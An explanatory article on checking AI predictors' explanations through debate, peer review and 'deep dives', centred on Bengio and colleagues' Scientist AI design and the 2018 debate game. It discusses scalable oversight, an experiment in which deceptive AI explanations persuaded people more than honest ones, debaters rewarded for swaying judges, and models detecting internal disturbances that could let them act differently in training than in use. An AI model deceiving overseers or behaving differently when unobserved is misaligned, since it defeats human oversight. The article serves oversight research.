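# Checking an AI predictor's explanations by debate and peer review

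## Why a predictor's explanation needs to be questioned

Debate and peer review are two ways of checking the reasons an AI predictor gives for a prediction. A predictor assigns a probability to a statement, given some context. For example, it might estimate the probability that a bridge will need repair within five years, given the bridge's inspection records. Many predictors can also give a summary explanation, which is a short list of claims supporting the probability. A person or a second AI can then challenge those claims, much as scientists challenge each other's results before a journal publishes them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed building this kind of questioning into a predictor they call the Scientist AI. In a later paper on the same design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson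 and colleagues (2026) write the predictor as a function Q, where Q(y | x) is its estimate of the probability of a statement y given a context x.

Simpler predictors are already on sale. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of FutureSearch's predictor, which is a large language model inside a program that takes it through a long research process. The blogger asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, roughly the aim of a new philanthropic project. Five minutes later the system returned 7%, with four reasons. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine work have failed. The project's timetable leaves little room for trials and approval before 2040. Few people may bother with regular nasal sprays against a mild illness. The country also doesn't routinely count colds, so nobody may be able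 to show that the rate had halved.

### Why the number alone is hard to check

Even in 2040, a single outcome will settle little. If colds have not halved, 7% will look sensible, but so would 1% or 30%. Forecasters therefore score many predictions together, usually with the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

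Scoring a predictor requires outcomes, but Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that these come too late for the long-range questions that matter most to decision makers. Old questions with known answers can partly substitute, but only if the tester knows that the answers were not in the model's training data. Research therefore focuses on short-range questions, and it is unclear how well success on them carries over to long-range ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a benchmark for AI forecasters, tried conditional questions ("if this party wins, how likely is a crash?") about a year before the post, and the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Some claims can never be resolved, such as whether a party's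 victory *caused* a recession, because nobody can observe the same year with the other party in office.

Predictions are hard to check when they concern the distant future, and also when the predictor knows more than the people who oversee it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) illustrates the second problem with chess. Anyone can see whether a chess engine wins its games, but no human plays well enough to judge whether its rating of a single position is correct.

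Forecasting may be approaching the same state. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the best models roughly level with superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a forecasting company with a stake in the matter, objects that the comparison uses human scores from a single exercise in 2024, while the models keep improving. A live contest also came close to a tie. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Most people who have to decide whether to trust a prediction are much weaker forecasters than those ten professionals, so they cannot simply check the number against their own judgment.

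### What a short explanation adds and what it leaves out

A summary explanation helps because it replaces one number that nobody can check with several smaller claims, some of which a reader can check today. Nobody can yet check a forecast about colds in 2040, but the FutureSearch system also cited a 2025 trial of germicidal ultraviolet light that found no significant reduction in infections, which anyone can look up. Reasons also make a prediction more usable. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI firm Preseen, argues that decision makers can do little with a lone probability because they need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. Publishers have started to print the reasons next to the numbers, as in Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which includes the reasoning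 of three AI forecasting firms. An explanation can also improve the prediction itself. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mathematical conjecture, where a good sketch of a proof may justify more confidence than an immediate guess.

An explanation short enough to read easily omits most of the grounds for the prediction. Two minutes into its work, the FutureSearch system had read sixteen websites and launched three subordinate agents, and four paragraphs can hold very little of that. The omissions can matter a great deal. The explanation ends with the remark that halving colds in fourteen years is an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". The possibility of such acceleration might well be the largest single consideration, but none of the four reasons addresses how likely it is before 2040 or how much of the 7% comes from it.

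Some of the grounds for a prediction may be impossible to list. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues compare a predictor to a physicist who knows the equations of flowing water but in daily life judges how water will move by quick intuition, which she may be unable to put into words. They expect their own system to make some predictions this way that are roughly correct but hard to interpret fully.

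An explanation can also be false and still convincing. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,192 people. Each participant rated twenty statements, either news headlines or trivia, on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". An AI system then gave its verdict, sometimes a wrong one, and the participant could revise the rating. Half the groups saw only the verdict, and half also saw a reason for it. Wrong verdicts changed people's ratings more when they came with a reason, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Neither a high score on a test of reflective thinking nor distrust of AI reliably protected people. However, people found a deceptive explanation less credible when its reason, even if true, would not have supported the verdict.

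The experiment is limited because GPT-3, now a very old model, wrote the explanations, and the researchers kept only the best of them. One of their published examples also seems to have its labels reversed. It classes "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and lists as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash, but flight recorders are in fact orange. If the item was used in that form, the study counted a correct explanation as a successful deception, which pushes the trivia results in the direction that the researchers report. The study tested headlines separately, so this item does not affect those results. The apparent mistake is also a small example of the problem, since the researchers write that each of them had verified the items independently.

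People in that study could accept an explanation or ignore it, but they could not ask questions about it. A deep dive is a request to justify one claim in an explanation in more detail, and the questioner can repeat the request on each answer as many times as she likes. A reader of the cold forecast might ask why so few people would use a nasal spray, receive a study of a similar product, and then ask who took part in the study and for how long. Readers can often see bad logic in the explanation itself, but they usually need a deep dive to find a false premise. A claim that sounds fine in one line may turn out to have no support after two more questions. However, the system may also support it with another claim that is just as false and just as plausible, because a system that can invent one convincing reason can perhaps invent the next. How well a deep dive works therefore depends a lot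 on who asks the questions and who judges the answers.

### Who asks, who answers and who decides

In a debate, one AI defends the explanation before a judge, an opposing AI attacks it, and each responds to the other. The judge, who may be a human or another AI, then decides whether to accept the claim. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures in autonomous AI systems and ways to remedy them, describes the judge as assessing the arguments rather than the underlying task. The judge of the cold forecast therefore need not know any virology. If the ultraviolet trial was too small to detect an effect, the opponent has to discover this and convince the judge of it.

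In peer review, a reviewer asks the predictor for its grounds without arguing for a rival answer, then weighs the replies. She can question the 7% without believing that 3% or 20% would be better. For example, she might notice that the fourth reason, the lack of a routine count, makes a *confirmed* halving less likely but doesn't affect whether colds really halve, and ask which of the two the predictor was estimating. The reviewer may also act as judge, though at scientific journals reviewers usually advise and an editor decides.

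In a debate, the opponent wins only if the judge rejects the claim, so it has a strong incentive both to find the worst flaw and to make a sound claim look bad. A peer reviewer has less incentive to do either.

Debate and peer review both belong to scalable oversight, which is research into how to supervise AI systems on work that their overseers cannot fully check themselves. Much of this research starts from the situation that *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes, in which a trusted but weaker judge has to evaluate a stronger, untrusted model. Debate is the better known of the two methods in this field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists it among the common techniques but cautions that such techniques might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports some progress in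 limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

### True, coherent and faithful

A questioner can test an explanation for three different properties, and it is easy to take success on one for success on another.

The explanation's claims may be true. "A 2025 trial of ultraviolet light found no significant reduction in infections" is true if there was such a trial and that was its result. The evidence for this is in the trial report, not in the predictor. A prediction can still be bad when every claim in its explanation is true. All four reasons about colds could be correct, and the 7% could still be far off because of something the explanation omits.

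It may be coherent, meaning that its stated probabilities are consistent with each other. The FutureSearch explanation presents its reasons as a chain of requirements that must all hold. Suppose a reviewer asks how likely each of the four links is, given that the earlier ones hold. The answers have to multiply to about 7%, which they do if each is near 51%. If the predictor gives 80%, 70%, 60% and 70%, the product is about 24% and at least one of the five numbers is wrong. (These links are conditional forecasts, the kind on which AI systems had the weaker record.)

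Coherence is attractive to test because the questioner doesn't need to know any of the answers. Fluri and colleagues give the example that a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. They found that even Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human player, sometimes changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69% when they rotated or mirrored the board in ways that make no difference to the game. At least one of the two estimates had to be badly wrong, though a questioner can't tell which from this test.

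Passing such a test proves much less than failing it, because a forecaster can be consistent and still be wrong throughout. Paleka and colleagues did find that the more consistent of the language models they tested in 2024 tended to have better Brier scores, with correlations above 0.9 on some checks. They then built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the inconsistencies. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks the program had worked on, but they did no better on other checks and were no more accurate. Consistency seems to be a useful sign of a good forecaster as long as nobody is optimising for it.

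Finally, an explanation may be faithful, meaning that it reports what the prediction really depended on. The four reasons about colds are faithful if they produced the 7%, and unfaithful if the system gives a low number to any ambitious charity and found the reasons afterwards. Faithfulness is independent of truth. A predictor can report its real grounds and be wrong because its data were poor; Bengio and colleagues say that a predictor that is honest in their sense can still be mistaken. It can also give true and relevant reasons for a number that it reached in some other way. A reviewer who confirms all of those reasons has learned something about colds but very little about whether to trust the system's next prediction. Further questions may not help. If the reviewer asks whether the 7% really rested on the four reasons, the reply comes from the same system and may be no more faithful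 than the explanation was.

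## The Scientist AI and its plan for explanations that can be questioned

In a single sentence of their February 2025 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues write that a human or another AI can ask the system for "a deep dive into why each argument is justified". Later they set a more demanding goal, that a user should generally be able to probe any part of a justification and get gradually more detailed explanations.

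### A world model and an inference machine

The 2025 design combines a world model, which generates theories about what causes what, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions.

The world model keeps many theories at once and weights each one by how probable the observed data would be if the theory were true, and by how simple the theory is. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its weight, so if two theories fit the data equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1024 of the other's weight. These weights form the Bayesian posterior over theories. To answer a question, the inference machine should average the predictions of all the theories, using the weights.

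The theories should be readable because, like theories in human science, they state causes and effects in ordinary language or mathematics. The inference machine is harder to interpret, because theories run from cause to effect and most questions don't. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, it is fairly easy to say how likely grass is to be wet if it is raining, but much harder to say how likely it is to be raining if the grass is wet, because the answer depends on every other way grass gets wet, including snow, sleet and sprinklers. Realistic questions involve far too many combinations of causes to add up, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the total. The network returns one number quickly, but nobody can tell from its weights how much each cause contributed.

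Go shows how different the two components can be. Its rules fit on about one page of code, while strong play takes a large neural network. A person can understand that page and still not know why the network prefers a move. Similarly, a user of the Scientist AI could understand every theory in the world model and not know why the answer to her question was 52%. The authors expect such answers to stay hard to interpret "unless we are willing to interrogate the Scientist AI", so the deep dive is their main way of making a prediction interpretable.

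### From "someone said X" to a probability

The 2026 paper describes the plan in terms of a Predictor and an Explainer, and it follows a claim in more detail from the raw text to the answer. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a bridge must close, and the training data include an inspector's report with the sentence "corrosion on the main girder is fast".

The developers record that the inspector said this sentence, along with the source and the date, rather than entering the sentence itself as a fact. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act, and it is true even if the inspector was wrong. Their example is the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The dataset would contain only the fact that the Society's FAQ stated this in 2025. By default, everything enters the data in this form except direct measurements, the output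 of executed code and proven statements.

The system still uses "corrosion is fast", but as a latent statement, which is a claim whose truth nobody has observed and which the Predictor uses to explain what it has observed. Whenever a query involves a record that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. It can add others, such as "the inspector looked at the wrong girder". An ordinary language model learns what an inspector would probably write next, but the Predictor also has to estimate whether the inspector was right.

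The authors expect factual statements to do well as explanations because one fact can account for many records. Fast corrosion, for example, would explain the inspector's report, a contractor's quote for new steel and a driver's complaint about rust. Without that fact, the Predictor would need a separate explanation for each.

It is less certain that the Predictor will understand "X is true" in the intended sense. It might come to treat "corrosion is fast" as if it meant "engineers would call the corrosion fast". The two claims are usually both true or both false, but they can differ when engineers share a mistake, and a deep dive would then return reasons for the wrong claim. Bengio and colleagues argue that training should discourage this shift, because the wrong meaning would fit less well with measurements, paraphrases, translations and contradictory claims. They treat this as an assumption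 that needs testing. One test they suggest is to give the Predictor pairs of queries that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about someone's assertion of it.

When the engineer asks her question, the Predictor can answer directly, in a single pass through the network. It can also take a slower route:

1. The Explainer proposes a small set of latent statements that bear on the question. It may also propose how they depend on each other.
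2. The Predictor assigns a probability to each statement. The Explainer has no influence on this step, and the authors describe it as "not an independent source of truth".
3. The system draws a truth value for each statement at random, according to these probabilities, and notes how likely the answer is given those values. It repeats this and averages the results.
4. The system returns the average, and it can return the latent statements too. The authors call this list an explanation trace.

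The engineer can question the trace, but a direct answer comes without one. Suppose the Predictor answers 35% directly and she asks why. The system then takes the slower route and arrives at 52%. The authors would probably count this as an improvement, since they expect the slower route to give more coherent predictions. But she asked about the 35% and received reasons for a different number.

### A deep dive into a bridge closure

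Let y be the statement that the bridge must close, z that corrosion is fast, and w that the corrosion sensors are calibrated. Suppose that the Predictor gives these probabilities:

- P(y | z) = 0.8 and P(y | not z) = 0.1
- P(z | w) = 0.8 and P(z | not w) = 0.2
- P(w) = 2/3

The probability of fast corrosion is an average over the two possibilities for the sensors, and the probability of closure is an average over the two possibilities for corrosion:

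P(z) = 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6

P(y) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52

The summary explanation might mention only z: the bridge has a 52% chance of having to close, because corrosion is probably fast. The engineer asks why the system thinks so, and learns that the estimate relies on the sensors. She looks in the maintenance log and finds that nobody has calibrated them for years, so w is false. She adds this to the context and asks again. The probability of fast corrosion is now 0.2, and the probability of closure is

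P(y | not w) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

One question and one look at a log have cut the prediction by more than half. The engineer could do this without knowing more about corrosion than the Predictor, because she had access to a fact it lacked.

The figure of 0.24 is correct only if w affects y only through z. This could easily be false, since safety rules might require a bridge to close whenever its sensors are unreliable, whatever the state of the steel. On their own, the five probabilities above are compatible with any value of P(y | not w) from 0 to 0.32. The value is highest if the bridge closes every time corrosion is fast and the sensors are uncalibrated (probability 1/15), and if all closures without fast corrosion (probability 0.04) also happen with uncalibrated sensors. Adding these two probabilities and dividing by the probability of uncalibrated sensors, 1/3, gives 0.32.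 The engineer should therefore also ask for P(y | z, not w) and P(y | not z, not w). A claim about how the statements depend on each other may also be wrong, and in the 2026 design the Explainer may leave it out of its proposal.

Suppose instead that the Predictor had reported P(z) as 0.9 and P(y) as 0.73. These numbers fit together, since 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, so a reader of the summary would notice nothing wrong. The problem appears only when the engineer asks about the sensors and receives the same three numbers as before. P(z) is a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.2, so it can't be higher than 0.8, whatever the probability that the sensors are calibrated. With P(w) at 2/3, it has to be 0.6. The explanation is therefore incoherent, but the engineer can't tell which number is wrong, as with the forecast about colds.

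Small mismatches prove much less, because the system estimates its averages from random draws. If it draws a truth value for z ten times and gets "true" seven times, it will report 0.59 for y instead of 0.52. Sampling error can't explain the 0.9, because every draw for w contributes either 0.8 or 0.2. Bengio and colleagues also accept that a real Predictor will never be perfectly consistent, so a questioner needs some rule for how large a gap to tolerate.

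Under the Scientist AI plan, training itself should remove explanations like the one with 0.9, because a rationale that does not support its conclusion violates the consistency constraints, and the training objective penalises such violations. But the Predictor could also reach 0.9 coherently. If it gave P(z | w) as 0.95 and P(z | not w) as 0.8, the weighted average could be exactly 0.9. The engineer might find it strange that corrosion is 80% likely to be fast even when the readings are worthless, and ask what else supports the claim. She can't settle that with arithmetic and needs evidence about the steel, such as a measurement with a different instrument.

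### What the design leaves open

The sentence that proposes the deep dive cites two papers on debate. One introduced the debate game, and the other developed a version in which the judge checks only one step of a long argument. But neither there nor in their discussion of interpretability do Bengio and colleagues set a protocol that says who chooses the claims to question, how many questions there can be, who decides whether an answer is good enough, and what happens to a prediction when one of its supporting claims fails. The 2026 paper cites neither debate paper, and it provides the trace but no procedure for examining it in more depth.

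Its components do suggest a procedure. The engineer could submit z as a new query, the Explainer would propose statements that bear on z, and she could repeat this for as many levels as she likes. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it can't adjust a later answer to protect an earlier one it no longer has. But she also has to supply the context each time, and any earlier answers she includes may influence the new ones. A careful questioner would therefore ask about z both with and without them.

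Averaging makes the trace harder to check. The Explainer can propose several sets of latent statements for the same question, and the system averages the resulting probabilities. If the set about corrosion leads to 52% and another set, about traffic loads, leads to 40%, the system reports 46%, and a user who sees only the statements about corrosion can't reproduce that number. The trace would need to contain every set, along with the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues say only that the system can return the proposed latent statements.

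Questioning also has to stop at recorded facts, because the Predictor takes them as true. The people who decide what counts as a fact therefore decide which claims a deep dive can question. In the 2026 paper, the theories that scientists publish count as communication acts, so the Predictor can treat a scientific consensus as possibly false. *The Case for Scientist AI* seems to classify facts differently. This plain-language account comes from LawZero, the organisation where Bengio and several co-authors are developing the design, and its examples of factual statements include "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" and the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024.

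Nobody is likely to dispute either example, but an average temperature depends on thermometers that someone had to calibrate. The same issue arises with the bridge. If the data contain the record "the sensor showed a loss of 0.3 mm", a deep dive can question whether the sensor was right. If they contain "the steel lost 0.3 mm", the Predictor takes the loss as given, and the calibration of the sensor no longer matters to its answer. The engineer could then find an error in how someone recorded the measurement only by going to the raw data herself.

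The system may also give a user no answer. Before it releases a prediction, a guardrail estimates how much releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the probability of a harm that the designers have specified. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55%, the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, and the user gets a symbol that means "no prediction". Deep dives would presumably go through the same filter, so a reviewer checking a forecast about an engineered virus could be denied the most important parts of the justification. Withholding them from the public is sensible, but it conflicts with the goal of letting users query any part of a justification, and developers would probably have to give some reviewers wider access.

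The guardrail defined by Bengio and colleagues compares releasing a probability with releasing nothing. It also leaves out the effect of the trace that comes with the probability. Danry and colleagues found that reasons can have a large effect of their own, so a guardrail for a system that explains itself should assess the number and the explanation together.

### Training to win and disinterested prediction

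A debate could supply much of the missing protocol, because it includes a motivated questioner and a final decision. But developers usually train debaters by rewarding them for persuading the judge, which seems incompatible with how the Predictor is supposed to learn. Bengio and colleagues do not discuss debate in the 2026 paper, so this conflict is an inference from the requirements they set.

Under Requirement 3.36, nothing in the training process may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the downstream consequences of its answers. This covers the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice between saved versions of it. The requirement is meant to produce a "disinterested" Predictor, one with no stake in what its predictions bring about. A judge's verdict is a consequence of what a debater says, so training the Predictor on verdicts would give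 it a stake in what the judge believes.

Rewarding the Predictor for winning practice debates during training might satisfy the letter of Requirement 3.36, since a practice debate arguably isn't a real use of the system and its verdict therefore isn't a consequence in the relevant sense. But unless the honest answer always wins, the reward conflicts with Requirement 3.34, under which the training objective must reach its minimum only when the Predictor's answers match the Bayesian posterior. Suppose the correct answer about the bridge is 52%, but judges more readily accept 70% because it sounds more decisive. A reward for winning would then push the Predictor away from the correct answer. Designers of debate protocols hope to ensure that the honest answer always wins, but the developers of a Predictor can't assume that it will.

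According to the paper's appendix on tool use, training the Predictor on feedback from its own interactions would take it outside the setting that the paper's safety argument covers. Training only the Explainer to debate would not help, because the final prediction averages over whatever statements the Explainer selects. An Explainer that had learned to pick persuasive reasons for closing the bridge could distort the 52% even if the Predictor judged each reason correctly.

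#### A separate debater

Developers could instead train a different AI to attack the Predictor's explanations and leave the Predictor unchanged. The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues allows this, because the code around the Predictor, called the Scaffold, can also use untrusted AI agents. They accept that the whole system may then be an agent even though the Predictor is not. They also require new documents to go through the same conversion as the training data. If the opponent says that the sensors are uncalibrated, the Predictor would receive the record "the opponent said that the sensors are uncalibrated" and estimate whether the claim is true. The opponent's skill with words should then have little effect on the Predictor, though it could still sway the judge.

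A debate of this kind would favor the opponent, which has learned to win, while the Predictor only reports probabilities. A judge may reject a sound estimate of 52% because a skilled opponent makes it look evasive. Training another debater to defend the explanation would make the debate fairer, but the defender's arguments need not be the Predictor's actual reasons for its prediction. It seems better to have the judge decide only narrow factual questions, such as whether anyone calibrated the sensors, and then have the Predictor calculate a new probability from the answers.

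This would also fit better with Requirement 5.19, under which any step outside the Predictor that selects what to release must follow explicit, audited criteria. A judge's impression of who argued better is much harder to audit than a rule that withdraws a prediction if the opponent shows that its probabilities contradict each other.

#### Debate at run time only

Another option is to hold debates only after training has finished. The Scaffold could query the system for the latent statements that most favour closing the bridge and those that most favour keeping it open, then show both lists to a judge. The debates would not change any network, so the Predictor could not learn to please the judge, but it also would not learn to argue well.

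Even this arrangement can break Requirement 3.36 by accident. Suppose a company trains five Predictors, runs debates with each, and keeps the one whose explanations judges accept most often. None of the debates changed a network, but the company has still selected a Predictor for its effect on judges. Bengio and colleagues explicitly rule out the very similar practice of choosing between saved versions according to their errors after deployment. Taken strictly, their rule stops developers from using debate results to decide which Predictor to keep. The restriction is awkward because most developers would want to discard a Predictor whose explanations judges keep rejecting.

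Predictors could probably still be compared on coherence, because a score for how well the answers to a fixed list of questions fit together depends only on the answers, not on how anyone reacts to them. The plan also allows later observations into the dataset for a future training run, as ordinary records. A record that a judge rejected a claim would then be evidence about the claim and the judge, without being a reward.

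#### A questioner with nothing to win

In the same appendix, Bengio and colleagues say that if a learned component decides which tools to use, it should be judged by whether it improves the training objective, rather than by any effect in the world. Developers could apply the same standard to an AI that chooses deep-dive questions, and reward it for finding the questions whose answers contradict each other most instead of making it a debater. Given the reported P(z) of 0.9, this questioner would have good reason to ask about the sensors, and it would gain nothing by making a sound claim look bad. This is closer to peer review than to debate, and it seems to fit the 2026 requirements best. But the questioner would have no reason to pursue the coherent version of the same error, in which P(z | not w) is 0.8, so someone would have to check the steel to find it.

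### What LawZero has built and tested

The 2026 paper consists of mathematical and informal arguments and reports no experiments. Bengio and colleagues list what converting text into facts and communication acts must achieve, but they do not provide a finished algorithm. They say they have not verified that current training methods can give the Predictor the abilities of an ordinary language model. The safety argument relies on dangerous Predictors being rare among those that score equally well in training. The authors support this assumption with an argument about geometry but have not established it for any specific danger.

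In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that the work was at an early stage. The methods they hoped to use for the world model had so far produced only short theories about narrow subjects, which a network much smaller than today's leading models could write. In the short term, they planned to fine-tune an existing leading model to generate explanatory hypotheses and use it as a guardrail for other AI systems. The 2026 paper keeps a version of this idea. Its authors say that the Predictor itself should not start from an existing language model, but that retraining one on the new objective and data could provide early evidence for the approach.

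LawZero's *Research* page lists the 2025 paper, a non-technical overview of the design and one set of experiments, but leaves out the 2026 paper. In the experiments, researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families while the models processed a certain sentence, either by switching off part of the activity or by adding random noise to it. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily answer this, often with perfect accuracy. With examples in the prompt, the models could also learn to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart.

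The researchers connect this result to training because developers have used the first kind of disturbance while training networks. A model that noticed it might be able to tell training from ordinary use. This matters for deep dives because a system with that ability could give coherent explanations in training and different ones later. But the experiments used ordinary language models, not the Predictor or the Explainer. They did not test whether any model behaves differently when it detects a disturbance, and they did not involve questioning explanations. LawZero leaves its account of the Explainer to later posts and says that the assumptions behind the design would benefit from empirical stress-testing.

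Researchers could run a first test of deep dives without a complete Scientist AI by fine-tuning an existing language model to support its predictions with latent statements and probabilities. They could plant a false premise, such as the claim that the sensors were calibrated, two levels below the summary, and count how often questioners find it and how often they reject a true premise.

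## The 2018 debate game

The debate game is the older of the two protocols that Bengio and colleagues cite for the deep dive. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can't judge directly. Developers often train a system by asking people which of its answers are better, but this stops working when the answers have flaws too subtle for people to notice. A second AI could point out the flaws. People may find its objections just as hard to judge, so the first AI replies, and the exchange continues until the dispute is about something a person can decide.

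### The rules

A game between two debaters, whom the paper calls Alice and Bob, goes as follows:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

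The judge needs instructions, for example to choose "the agent who said the most useful true thing". Nobody assigns the debaters sides, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

Alice and Bob can be two copies of one network that learns by playing against itself, as the Go program AlphaZero did. People are too slow to judge every game, so a separate model can learn to predict their verdicts and judge most games in their place. If training has worked, the system gives answers that would survive a debate, so it can state them without holding one.

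A deep dive is different because it examines one prediction when a user asks about it. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on debate, said that a debater's apparent win is evidence for its answer only if the opponent has raised the relevant criticisms. So an engineer who holds a single debate about whether her bridge must close learns little unless she already knows that the opponent is good at finding mistakes.

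### Why lying should be harder

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the judge and the subject.

Informal games with photographs gave OpenAI's researchers some hope. *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that announced their paper, describes a game in which two players saw a picture of a cat or a dog and the judge did not. The players could say anything, but each could also reveal one pixel, which was always genuine. Suppose the honest player says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye, and the liar replies that it is a blade of grass. If it were grass, the rectangle should also be green at its top or bottom, so the liar has to explain that too. Each new lie must fit the earlier ones. Eventually the players disagree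 about a single pixel, and the honest player reveals it.

The honest player usually won. This may be partly because people are slow to invent consistent details. OpenAI's players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar. An AI liar might not be slowed down in this way.

For honesty to be the winning strategy, the judge must also be able to check some of what the debaters claim. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of a coin flip that the debaters saw and the judge did not, which argument cannot settle. The debaters must be about equally strong, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that the other fails to refute.

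Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies in which neither debater could do better by changing only its own. Training must also find such an equilibrium and stay near it, and they knew of no theory that guarantees this. Two honest debaters might forget how to expose lies, and one could then start lying again and win for a while. Training against older versions of the opponent sometimes prevents such cycles.

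### One path through a tree of arguments

In the paper's main example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, she resigns and Bali wins.

The debaters could also have argued about beaches, prices, jet lag or summers in Alaska, but they didn't. All the arguments they could have made form a tree, with a branch for each possible reply. The correct answer may depend on the whole tree, but the judge sees only one path through it. If a claim depends on ten others, each of which depends on ten more, and so on, there are a million claims at the sixth level, but six choices are enough to reach any one of them.

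One path can be enough because the attacker helps choose it. If Alice's answer is false but follows from the claims it rests on, at least one of those claims must be false. Bob attacks that claim, then a false claim beneath it, until he reaches something the judge can see is wrong. If all of Alice's claims are true, Bob has no false claim to find. So when a strong opponent attacks the branch he thinks weakest and still loses, the judge has evidence that the other branches would also have survived his attack. A loss by a poor opponent is much less evidence, because he may have missed the bad branch.

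This way of arguing would seem strange to most people. If Alice responds to Bob's suggestion of Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, she should lose even if Hawaii is the best destination, because Bob has already shown that Alaska isn't. Bob also needs to refute only one of Alice's claims to win, however good the others are.

Forecasts fit this pattern badly because a forecaster usually combines several weak reasons. Showing that one of the four reasons about colds is doubtful does not show that 7% is wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high. The Scientist AI's Predictor would already supply such numbers. But the judge would have to decide whether a stated confidence of 60% should have been 40%, and Irving and colleagues warn that people often find probabilistic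 arguments hard to judge.

### What a judge can decide with help

Irving and colleagues make the argument about trees more precise by replacing the human judge with a computer program H. The program must finish in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

On its own, H can answer only questions that are easy to solve. With one advocate, it can also answer questions in NP, the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. For example, finding a school timetable without clashes can take a long time, but a program can quickly check a proposed one.

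A single advocate is much less useful for a question such as whether the first player can force a win at Go. Showing one won game proves little, because the loser might have had a better move. The judge needs an opponent who looks for that move. If Alice makes one statement x about a question q and Bob makes one reply y, Alice can win when

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. Longer debates add more alternations of "there is" and "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, two perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains much harder problems than NP, but nobody has proved it.

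The paper illustrates this with counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18. Asked how many are in each half, she says 11 up to 32 and 8 above it. The judge checks only that these add up to 19. Bob knows that the upper half contains 7, so he challenges the 8, and Alice has to split that range too. Bob keeps challenging whichever half has the extra prime, and after six challenges in total Alice may be left claiming that 51 is prime. The judge divides 51 by 3, and Bob wins. A range a million times as long would take only about twenty more challenges. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no winning challenge.

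The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move, and that the judge makes no mistakes. To answer honestly, Alice has to know the correct count. For n-bit numbers, the best method the paper cites takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or roughly 10^30 for 200-bit numbers, so she may be unable to give the true answer even though the judge's work is trivial. The later doubly-efficient protocol tries to reduce this computation. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

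In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show that the judge can do even less work, measured by how many bits of the question and transcript the judge has to read. They prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, this number needs to grow only with the logarithm of the question's length. For a question of a million bits, they give a figure of around 20 bits.

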